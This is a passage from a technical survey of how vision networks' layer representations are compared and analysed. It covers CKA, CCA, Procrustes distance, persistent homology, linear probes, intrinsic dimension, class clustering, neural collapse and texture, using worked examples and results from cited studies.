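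| Change to layer A | Correlation of same-numbered neurons | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the neurons | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotate by 45° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Double all activations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shrink neuron 2 to a tenth | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Delete neuron 2 | 1 (for neuron 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

### Which changes should a score ignore?

All three scores stay the same when a whole layer is rotated or rescaled, but only CCA stays the same when neurons are rescaled individually. This is a good argument for CCA, since a neuron's scale is arbitrary as long as the next layer's weights compensate for it.

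Any invertible linear change to a layer is a rotation, then stretching or shrinking along the axes, then another rotation. A score that ignores rotations and the scale of individual neurons must therefore ignore every invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score gives the same result for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are images, so it cannot distinguish between such layers. This is because, with enough dimensions, a suitable linear change can move any 1,000 points to any other 1,000 positions.

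Convolutional networks often reach this limit. A whole-image vector at block 4c has 100,352 entries, while ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 images, so CCA would find perfect correlations between two unrelated layers of that size. For this reason, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) had to leave a weighted version of CCA out of their experiments on image classifiers in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

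Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale isn't arbitrary in practice. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar directions of large variance. Distances between images depend mainly on those directions, and these distances are useful for other tasks. CCA gives the large-variance directions no more weight than directions that contain mostly noise.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten networks with the same ten-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. The two versions of SVCCA picked it 9.9% and 15.1% of the time, which is about as often as guessing would.

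This is strong evidence that CKA detects something consistent about depth. But the test assumes that two training runs produce essentially the same layers, so scores that ignore real differences between the runs do better on it. Ding and colleagues found that networks trained from different random weights can behave very differently on unusual inputs, even when they do equally well on ordinary ones. Some sensitivity to the training run may therefore be desirable.

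### What heatmaps of layers show

Researchers often score every pair of layers and plot the results as a heatmap. Doing this with CKA takes a lot of memory, since the unfolded activations of 10,000 images at block 4c alone occupy about four gigabytes. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) computes CKA from small batches of images to make it practical for larger networks.

Neighbouring layers usually get high similarity scores, so exceptions are more informative. Kornblith and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but repeating the layers more times reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the network looked very similar to the last layer. To check whether those layers were redundant, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped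 rising less than halfway through the network.

The heatmap for a 62-layer ResNet, by contrast, looked like a grid, because layers just after a shortcut connection resembled one another while layers inside the blocks did not. This happens because the shortcuts carry activations from one block to the next. Layers with the same grid size were also more similar to each other than to layers with other grid sizes.

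Heatmaps can compare different networks too. When Kornblith and colleagues compared shallow and deep networks, the extra layers of the deep one appeared to fit between the layers of the shallow one. Wider networks were more similar to each other than narrow ones were, and early layers became alike at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to networks trained on either dataset, so the similarity doesn't come from the architecture alone.

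Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow layers during training and found that the early ones settle into their final form first. This result may still hold even though SVCCA did badly at matching layers between networks. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA gives too much weight to unimportant directions, which differ between training runs but are more stable within a single network.

One way to match the layers of two networks is to take the brightest square in each row of a similarity heatmap, which might pair layer 7 of one network with layer 9 of the other. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, point out that this can match several layers to the same partner and leave others with none. The matches can also change when the comparison runs in the other direction, and very wide layers may look similar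 to every layer. Shah and Khosla instead spread each layer's weight over the layers of the other network so that each of those layers receives the same total weight.

The same method matches individual neurons, so its result, unlike CKA's, can change when a layer's activations are rotated. Shah and Khosla tested it on vision transformers rather than convolutional classifiers. For one pair of networks, the correlation between one network's real activations and those predicted from the other rose from 0.20 to 0.58 when they allowed rotations before matching. Much of what those two networks share is therefore spread over many neurons.

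### How CKA can mislead

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which a layer varies most. Kornblith and colleagues make this visible by rewriting the formula as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of the first layer along its direction $i$, and $u_i$ lists where the images fall along that direction. The symbols $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ do the same for the second layer. Each pair of directions counts in proportion to the product of its variances.

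Suppose a layer has a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others. Deleting the 99 weaker directions removes about half of the variance, but the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is still 0.995. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.58, which reflects the change much more clearly.

Ding and colleagues tested this sensitivity on the last layer of BERT, a language model. They deleted directions, weakest first, until the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer of a separately trained model. Measured with CKA, this happened only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a simple two-class classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). It happened at about 85% with Procrustes distance and about 55% with the weighted version of CCA.

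Because CKA gives more weight to strong directions, it can also distort comparisons between regions or layers. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found that, in brain data, CKA inflated the alignment of a higher visual area and reduced that of early visual areas, whose finer structure is spread over more dimensions. The overall pattern still agreed well with the one from RSA (correlation 0.91).

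Outliers can also distort CKA, a problem that *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) traces through several earlier papers. For example, suppose two layers have one neuron each. On four images, the first neuron outputs 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the second outputs 0, 0, 1 and −1, so the layers' CKA is 0. Adding a fifth image for which both neurons output 10 raises the CKA to 0.95, although the outputs on the first four images have not changed.

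In some ResNets, the images with plain backgrounds and unusually large norms are outliers of this kind. A block of similar layers in a heatmap may therefore come from a few images rather than from how the layers treat most of the dataset. A simple check would be to remove the images with the largest norms and recompute the heatmap.

Small samples push the standard CKA score upwards. If two layers each contain p unrelated random numbers for each of n images, their expected CKA is about

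$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

Two layers with nothing in common would still get a similarity score of 0.34 with 512 neurons and 1,000 images. The score would fall to 0.05 with 10,000 images, but it would be 0.95 for unfolded vectors at block 4c with 5,000 images. This bias is usually smaller for real activations, which depend on each other and have fewer effective dimensions. It arises because each image has a large dot product with itself in both layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* uses a corrected estimator that starts by setting these dot products to zero.

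The number of images needed also depends on how much weight the comparison gives to close neighbours. CKA can give them more weight by replacing dot products with a function that falls off with distance. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images. A strongly local version varied slightly more, even with 30,000, because fine details depend more on which images are in the sample.

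A low CKA score can also mislead. In layer A, shrinking one neuron's activations to a tenth lowers CKA almost as much as deleting the neuron, although a later layer could easily compensate for the shrinking. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two networks can rank all distances between images in exactly the same order and still fail a test based on CKA, for example because one network stretches large distances more than the other. Scores based only on each image's nearest neighbours would treat these networks as identical.

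### Comparing the shapes of two clouds

Persistent homology describes a point cloud by its connected pieces, loops and holes, without referring to neurons. For layer A's square, the method starts with four separate points and raises a distance threshold from zero, joining two points once the threshold reaches the distance between them. At 1.41 the four sides of the square appear, connecting the points into one piece and enclosing a hole. At 2 the diagonals appear, and the hole disappears because the method fills in every triangle whose corners are all joined.

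A persistence diagram plots each feature by the thresholds at which it appears and disappears. The loop in layer A is the point (1.41, 2). Layer B has the same diagram. Layer C, where two of the images coincide and all four lie on a line, has no loop.

Comparing two diagrams requires matching their points. A point with no counterpart in the other diagram can be matched to the diagonal, where features would appear and end at the same threshold. The sliced Wasserstein distance speeds up the matching by projecting both diagrams onto a line, where the best match pairs the points in order. It measures the gaps between paired points and averages the result over lines at many angles.

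Purvine and colleagues applied this distance to the layers of ResNet-18, using batches of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the vector with the largest norm from each image. The heatmap showed a grid pattern similar to the one Kornblith and colleagues had found with CKA. Because the two methods are so different, this agreement makes it less likely that the grid is an artefact of CKA.

They then trained 100 copies of the network from different random weights. For layer 9 of one copy, they made two lists of distances, one to every layer of the same copy and one to every layer of another copy. The correlation between the two lists averaged about 0.907 over the other 99 copies, and the average for all layers was about 0.910. So the distances between layers hardly depend on the training run.

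Some of this stability may come from the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles the thresholds at which features appear and disappear, and Purvine and colleagues don't mention rescaling the clouds. Typical distances differ between layers, as their mapper radii show. If these scales are similar across training runs, the distances between diagrams could be consistent even if the shapes were not. Repeating the comparison after rescaling all the clouds to have the same average distance between points would test this.

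The method also failed Ding and colleagues' sensitivity test. Purvine and colleagues deleted the weakest directions from a layer, measured its distance from the original, and compared that with the distance between separately trained networks. How much they could delete before the first distance exceeded the second depended heavily on the layer's depth. They suspect that taking only one vector per image partly caused the failure.

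Persistent homology also ignores which image each point represents. Suppose layer D puts images 1, 2, 3 and 4 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These are the same corners as in layer A, but images 1 and 2, which were opposite each other, are now neighbours. The two layers' diagrams are identical, so the distance between them is 0, while CKA drops to 0.5. A layer could swap the positions of cats and trucks without changing its diagram. The method is therefore useful for comparing the shapes of two clouds, but not for checking whether two layers treat the same images alike.

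### Do similar layers mean similar behaviour?

Two networks can have a high CKA score and still behave very differently. Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, removed the smallest weights from several image models, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and compared each model with its original version. CKA often stayed above 0.8 after they removed 40% of the weights, while accuracy tended to fall much more steeply, especially in transformers. Conversely, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning* that one can change the score greatly without substantially changing a network's behaviour.

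Sirikova and Chan also compared models with each other on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Transformers were similar to one another, convolutional networks less so, and similarity between the two groups was consistently lower. The choice of score still mattered for some pairs. CKA and Procrustes distance diverged significantly for 4 of 21 pairs in a separate comparison on ImageNet-style photographs.

Ding and colleagues used 100 ResNet-14s, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, to test whether networks whose layers differed more also differed more in accuracy on corrupted images, such as noisy or low-contrast ones. The average rank correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA, so neither score was of practical use for this. Both did better at distinguishing layers of different depths. When the researchers trained simple CIFAR-100 classifiers on the layers' activations,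 differences in the classifiers' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.51 with CKA and 0.49 with Procrustes distance.

A high centered kernel alignment (CKA) score indicates only that two layers arrange a particular set of images similarly along the directions in which their activations vary most. The layers may still use different neurons, and the networks may make different mistakes. To show that two classifiers are interchangeable, a researcher also has to compare their outputs, including on unusual images.

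### Benchmarks and newer scores

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 scores on networks whose similarities they could establish another way. Two of their six tests use ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and check whether a score reflects differences in their accuracy or individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained differently. Some groups learned from partly random labels, some from images with an artificial mark that gave away the label, and some from images with more distortions. A good score should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether a score rates layers as less similar the farther apart they are.

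The table gives results for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between an image's nearest neighbours in two layers. If an image has ten neighbours in each layer and five appear in both, there are 15 different neighbours in total and the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. The best possible result in every row is 1.

| Test | CKA | Jaccard | Procrustes | SVCCA | RSA |
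|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Label-revealing marks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Image distortions | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Across all the vision networks and tests, Jaccard similarity did best and CKA came eighth. But on this ResNet-18, CKA does better than Jaccard similarity in three tests, ties in two and does worse only on individual predictions, so an overall ranking is a poor guide to the best score for a particular network and question. Most scores make it easy to identify networks that learned from random labels or from an artificial mark, but none is much help in telling which of two ordinary training runs gave a more accurate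 network. Except in the test of distance between layers, the benchmark uses only each network's last hidden layer, so its results may not hold for the middle of a network.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to strengthen the weak link with accuracy by using diffusion geometry, which describes a cloud of points through random walks between them. They shift and rescale the table of dot products so that each row lists the probabilities of stepping from one image to another. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for walks of several steps, so two images can count as related through a chain of others. Multi-scale CKA compares two layers by these longer walks. Another version multiplies the tables of several layers to summarize a whole network, which removes the need to choose a single layer. They combined this version with distance correlation,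 a close relative of CKA.

These are the correlations with differences in accuracy for four convolutional networks:

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| Multi-scale CKA | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Several layers, distance correlation | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

For each network, one of the new scores beats all 24 older ones. But that score differs between the ResNets and the VGGs, which are older networks without shortcut connections, and nobody could have known in advance which to use. Each correlation also comes from only 45 pairs of networks. Even if the pairs were independent, chance alone would move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, and they aren't independent because each network belongs to nine of them. The improvement from 0.36 to 0.38 on ResNet-18 is far too small to matter. The gains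 on the VGGs are larger, but we would need many more trained copies to tell whether they are real.

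## What changes in the activations from the first layer to the last?

CKA can show that a middle layer and a late layer arrange images differently, but not how. The late layer might separate the classes better, spread the images over fewer directions, or discard details such as colour, and researchers measure each of these separately. Unless noted otherwise, the measurements below use one vector per image, either the flattened activation tensor or an average over positions, so the results may not hold for image patches.

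### How easily can a classifier read off the class?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave their probes the same form as a network's last layer. Each probe outputs softmax($Wh + b$), where $h$ is the layer's activations and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's trained parameters.

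A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer it is computed from, but it can make the information easier to use. Suppose the label is whether two neighbouring pixels differ. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are "same", and the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are "different". No cut-off on a weighted sum of the two pixels separates these groups. A layer with two rectified filters, one for right minus left and one for left minus right, turns both "same" pairs into (0, 0) and the "different" pairs into (1, 0) and (0, 1). A cut-off on the sum of the two activations then separates the groups.

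For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions and measured the probes' errors on validation images:

| Layer | Numbers per image | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| End of stage 1 | 256 | 88% |
| End of stage 2 | 512 | 76% |
| End of stage 3 | 1,024 | 51% |
| End of stage 4 | 2,048 | 31% |

Most of the drop in error seems to come from depth, although later probes also have more inputs, which alone could lower it. The error fell from 77% to 51% within stage 3, where the width is constant, and it didn't fall when the width doubled at the start of that stage. Errors also fell steadily in Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, where each probe used 1,000 randomly chosen activations.

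Training optimizes only for separable classes at the last layer, so the steady improvement in separability across the earlier layers is a by-product. Some of that improvement may not need training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the error of probes on a small untrained network fell from 8% to 2% with depth.

### How many dimensions does the cloud fill?

A layer may have 100,000 activations per image, although the points these activations define lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a place on that surface. A circle drawn in a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle identifies any point on it.

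The usual way to estimate it for activations uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If $d$ is large, the count rises so steeply that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. More precisely, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, so its median is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two and only 1.007 in a hundred. For $N$ points, the logarithm of the likelihood is

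$$N\ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i$$

and it is highest at

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3. The logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.095 and 0.262, which add up to about 0.945, so the estimate is 4/0.945, or about 4.2. (Four points are far too few for a real estimate.)

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied this method to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven large categories. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then fell. In the ResNets and the VGGs, it peaked between 100 and 120, 20% to 40% of the way through the network.

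They then measured the last hidden layer with about 2,000 images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, and networks with lower estimates made fewer mistakes on new images. The correlation with top-5 error was 0.94, which is striking because the estimates were computed from training images without their labels. However, more accurate networks also differ from less accurate ones in many other ways.

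Two comparisons suggest that the pattern comes from learning. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate stayed nearly flat. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on digits with shuffled labels, the network memorised all the training examples, but the estimate rose in its second half instead of falling.

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 straight directions to account for 90% of the variance, while the neighbour method gave an estimate of about 18 dimensions. The researchers conclude that the points lie on curved surfaces, just as a circle extends along two straight axes although one coordinate is enough to locate a point on it.

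### The early rise can't be a rise in dimension

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that the standard reading of this curve is wrong. Convolutions, rectifiers, pooling and shortcut connections can each stretch distances only up to a fixed factor. Such maps, called Lipschitz maps, can bend, fold or flatten a shape but never raise its dimension. For example, they can't turn a line into a filled square. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet in a ResNet-34 the estimates rose even within single classes, so mixing classes of different dimensions doesn't explain the contradiction.

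Ansuini and colleagues added a different random amount of brightness to each digit image. This stretched the cloud greatly in one direction, and the estimate at the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. The digits still varied in shape as much as before, but differences in brightness now dominated the distances between neighbours. A network trained on these images showed the rise and fall seen in large networks, while one trained on the original digits had no early rise. The early layers apparently removed the brightness differences, so the estimator could detect the remaining variation.

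*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation for spurious rises. For its synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily through deep convolutional networks, with no initial rise.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates track how evenly the variance is spread over directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

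Two directions have an entropy of 0.06 when their shares are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 when their shares are equal. Across layers, the entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

This account is plausible, but the only evidence for it so far is the similarity of two curves. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding that the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance changed in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. Checking whether the entropy stays flat in an untrained network would be a good test.

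The fall in the estimate in the late layers doesn't contradict the theorem, but the dimension itself may not be falling. If stretched digits can look three-dimensional, a last layer with an estimate of 12 might have about a dozen directions that dominate the distances between activations. The estimate is still linked with accuracy, whether or not it measures dimension.

### When do images of one class become neighbours?

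Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 training images from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet-152. For each image, they measured the share of its 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. This share was still 0.10 at layer 142, then rose to 0.72 over the last ten or so layers.

They also looked for groups without using the labels. Their method estimates how densely the points are packed around each image, then links the image to its nearest neighbour in a denser region. Following these links leads to a density peak, and all images that reach the same peak form a group. Two peaks count as separate only if the dip in density between them is deep enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

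| Layer | Main groups |
|---|---|
| Input | Light images and dark images |
| 34 | A single group |
| 97 to 142 | Mostly animals and mostly manufactured objects |
| 145 | Kinds such as insects, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles begin to split off |
| 148 | More groups, including single classes such as "piggy bank" |
| 152 onwards | About one group per class |

The division into light and dark thus disappears before one useful for classification forms. At layer 34, the points form something like a high-dimensional sphere, with a few very simple images, such as dots on plain backgrounds, near its centre. One image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. The division into animals and objects is loose, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In the last layer, relatively dense regions still connect the groups for related classes. A tree built from these connections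 looks much like a biological family tree, with dog breeds close together and mammals apart from birds and reptiles.

This sudden change is compatible with the steady improvement of the probes, because a probe can use one informative direction and ignore all the others, while the distance to a neighbour depends on every direction. Suppose two classes have the values 0 and 1 on one axis, and 100 other axes vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. A probe can separate the classes perfectly, but the nearest neighbours are almost a random mix, because the random axes add an average of 200 to the squared distance between two images and a difference in class adds only 1. If a later layer shrinks the random axes to a hundredth of their size, they add an average of only 0.02, so each image's nearest neighbours are from its own class, while the probe's accuracy stays the same.

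The same reasoning explains why linear CKA rises gradually towards the output layer. Doimo and colleagues found that a version of CKA that counts only very close neighbours reproduced the sharp transition.

The sharpness may also come partly from using whole-image vectors. Layer 142 is the last one on the 14×14 grid, and the next stage has a 7×7 grid. Distances between these vectors depend on where things are in the picture, and this matters less on a coarser grid. The step from layer 151 to 152, which appears to be the averaging over positions, alone raised the share of neighbours in common with the output layer from 0.35 to 0.73. Repeating the analysis with averaged vectors at every layer would show how much of the jump comes from the classes themselves.

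The share of same-class neighbours rose more smoothly, without such a jump, for CIFAR-10 and a modified version of MNIST. Doimo and colleagues attribute this to the simpler tasks, whose classes do not form a deep hierarchy.

### How much room does a class take up?

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured separability in a way that connects it to the shape of each class's manifold, the set of all points in that class. If P classes in a layer of N neurons are divided at random into two groups, a flat boundary can almost always separate the groups when P/N is below a certain value, and almost never when it is above. That value is the layer's capacity, $\alpha_c$.

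If each class is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each class consists of M points with no structure, it is 2/M. A class that extends without limit in D randomly oriented dimensions gives

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{D + \tfrac12}$$

With 1,000 neurons, this formula allows about 12 classes of 80 dimensions or 49 classes of 20 dimensions. Real classes have a limited size, so the capacity also depends on their radius compared with the distance between their centres.

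In AlexNet, the average dimension of a class fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the relative radius fell from over 1.4 to 0.8. These figures come from the top-scoring 10% of images in each class, which are probably easier than typical ones. With all the roughly 1,000 images per class, capacity was lower in absolute terms but improved more, from the level of randomly grouped points at the input to about ten times that level in the last layers. An untrained network showed very little improvement.

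The dimension in this theory describes how widely a class spreads in the directions that matter for placing a boundary, which is different from its intrinsic dimension. It can therefore rise from one layer to the next without contradicting any theorem, and it rose in the middle layers.

Most of the gain in capacity came in the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, which agrees with the late grouping in ResNet-152, another standard ImageNet network. Probes stopped improving less than halfway through the very deep CIFAR-10 network of Kornblith's group, but that network had more layers than it could use. Even where a probe stops improving, later layers may still be bringing the activations for each class closer together.

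### Neural collapse

Training can go on long after a network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven datasets for 300 or 350 rounds through the data, well past this point. The last layer's vectors gradually approached a very simple arrangement:

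- All images of a class move towards one point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall mean.
- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's choice becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The angle between the means follows from the symmetry. Take C vectors of length 1 that add up to zero, with the same angle θ between every pair. The squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$, which must be zero, so

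$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with an angle of 120° between any two classes, measured from the triangle's center. With ten classes the angle is about 96°, and with 1,000 it is just over 90°.

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images, and it doesn't fully carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training data but found that a ResNet-18's vectors for CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse. The vectors for training images can therefore make the classes look much more tightly clustered than they would be for new images.

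Complete collapse would also erase the hierarchy of classes that Doimo and colleagues found, because every class would be equally far from every other. Their ResNet-152 had not collapsed completely, since more than a quarter of an image's neighbours belonged to other classes even among training images. This is probably because its training stopped well before that point. Activations approach collapse over long training, but a finished classifier may not have reached it.

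In the ResNets, the collapsing vectors are averages over positions, so two images can have the same average even when their patch vectors differ. In the toy layer, an image with (2, 0) at three positions and zeros elsewhere has the same average as one with (1, 0) at six positions and zeros elsewhere. In Karjauv's test of ResNet-50, only a third of the positions overlapping an object gave the correct class, which suggests that patch vectors remain far from collapsed.

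### Do layers simplify the topology?

Topology describes how a shape is connected and what holes it has, ignoring distances and angles. If one class forms a disc and another forms a ring around it, no straight line separates them, so the network has to rearrange them. *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020), the best-known study of this idea, treats the activations as point clouds and uses persistent homology to follow their topology through the layers.

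In *Topological Deep Learning*, Hajij and Istvan (2021) give a small example of how layers can bring separated parts of a class together. They trained a network with a few narrow, fully connected layers on points from a ring, in which one class occupied two pieces separated by the other class. The third layer flattened the ring almost to a curve. Later layers folded the curve so that the two pieces came together.

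A network whose first layer has fewer neurons than the input has coordinates must fail on some datasets, however many layers follow. Suppose one class is a disc, the other is a ring around it, and the first layer has a single neuron with weights (1, 0). The point (0, 0.5) in the disc and the point (0, 1.5) in the ring then produce the same first-layer output, so every later layer also gives the same output for both. This particular obstacle doesn't arise for whole images in ResNet-18, whose first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816 activations.

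It is much harder to tell whether the activations for real photographs become topologically simpler. Nobody knows how many holes the set of all possible dog pictures has, and we can detect in a sample only holes larger than the gaps between its points. The shape of each class could become simpler, but the entire cloud of activations in ResNet-152 doesn't, since it goes from two density peaks to one and then to hundreds.

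Even the separation into classes isn't strictly topological, because each layer is a continuous function and can't split a connected shape into pieces. If a chain of in-between images connects photographs of cats and dogs in pixel space, the chain stays connected in every layer. The network can only stretch it so thin that hardly any real photographs lie on it. A gap in an activation cloud is therefore evidence that images are rare there, but it doesn't prove that the space has split.

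### Newer networks don't always change steadily

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier from 2022, with three vision transformers. To see what the early layers respond to, they selected images with high, medium and low values of edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these categories with it, compared with 15.2% by chance.

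The share fell considerably in the late layers of ConvNeXt and of the transformer trained to classify. It stayed high in DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, even though DINOv2's late layers also grouped images by meaning. Late layers can therefore represent what an object is without losing its colours and edges. Classifiers probably discard these details because their training doesn't reward keeping them.

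ConvNeXt's layers also changed irregularly. Mahaut and Baroni took each image's nearest neighbour in one layer and checked how far down the list of neighbours it was in another. On a scale where 0 means the same nearest neighbours and 1 means no relation, the difference between a middle layer and layer 5 was about 0.2. It rose to 0.3 at layer 6 and fell below 0.2 at layer 7. The accuracy of probes for single classes also varied irregularly. For "pizza", it reached 100% early in the network, then fell and kept jumping up and down. Different classes were easiest to detect at different layers.

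This qualifies but doesn't refute the steady improvement that Alain and Bengio found. Their probes distinguished all 1,000 classes at once, so classes that got better at a layer could offset one that got worse. The single-class probes also had very little test data. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and holding out a tenth of them gives about five for testing, so one or two mistakes can change the accuracy a lot. Small test sets can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy changed much more smoothly across the layers of the classification transformer under the same test.

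Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the irregularity may come from convolution, which combines only nearby positions. But two ConvNeXt versions with different training changed more smoothly from layer to layer, so the architecture can't be the only cause. The older measurements came mostly from AlexNet, VGGs and ResNets. Given these results, it's worth repeating those measurements on newer convolutional networks before applying the same conclusions to them.

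### Does texture disappear?

If classifiers discard low-level detail, one might expect texture to fade with depth. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, found the opposite in 12 convolutional classifiers. They described each image by a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons responds at the same positions:

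$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_{p,i}\,h_{p,j}$$

Here $h_{p,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at position $p$. In the toy image, the vector (2, 0) occurs three times, so $G_{11}$ is 12 and the other entries are 0. Moving the edge sideways doesn't change the matrix. A corner, with the vector (1, 1), adds 1 to $G_{12}$, while separate vertical and horizontal edges add nothing. The matrix therefore shows which features occur together in a patch, unlike an average over positions.

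De Paolis and colleagues computed these matrices at five depths for 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "woven" and "scaly". They used an algorithm to divide the matrices into 47 clusters and measured how much information an image's cluster gave about its class. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The amount generally increased with depth but never exceeded about 2.7 bits, roughly enough to narrow 47 possibilities down to seven. The networks that best predict brain activity and human object recognition didn't do better on textures than the others.

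The two findings are compatible because Mahaut and Baroni's "texture complexity" is a simple statistic of brightness changes between pixels, whereas recognising something as woven requires a combination of features at a larger scale. A late layer could represent the weave without representing that statistic. The results also come from different descriptions of an image, since the Gram matrix is designed to discard the layout of objects.

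Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than people do, while people rely more on shape. De Paolis and colleagues cite later studies that found that the layers represent both shape and texture, and that the preference for texture arises mainly in the final step, where the network turns its last activations into a decision.

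## Does each neuron stand for one thing?

Rotating the whole activation space would not change most measurements that follow activations from layer to layer. A rotation turns every neuron into a mixture of neurons, but it preserves each image's nearest neighbours, the estimated dimension and the accuracy of a linear probe. Such measurements therefore can't show whether one neuron's activation means anything on its own.

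In linear algebra, a basis is a set of directions from which one can build every vector in a space. A layer's neurons are a basis in this sense because they are the axes of its activation space. Researchers also ask whether neurons are a basis in a stronger sense, with each neuron representing one feature. If so, one can read an activation vector entry by entry, for example as some fur, a lot of snout and no wheel. If not, the entries are still coordinates, but each one need not correspond to a single feature.

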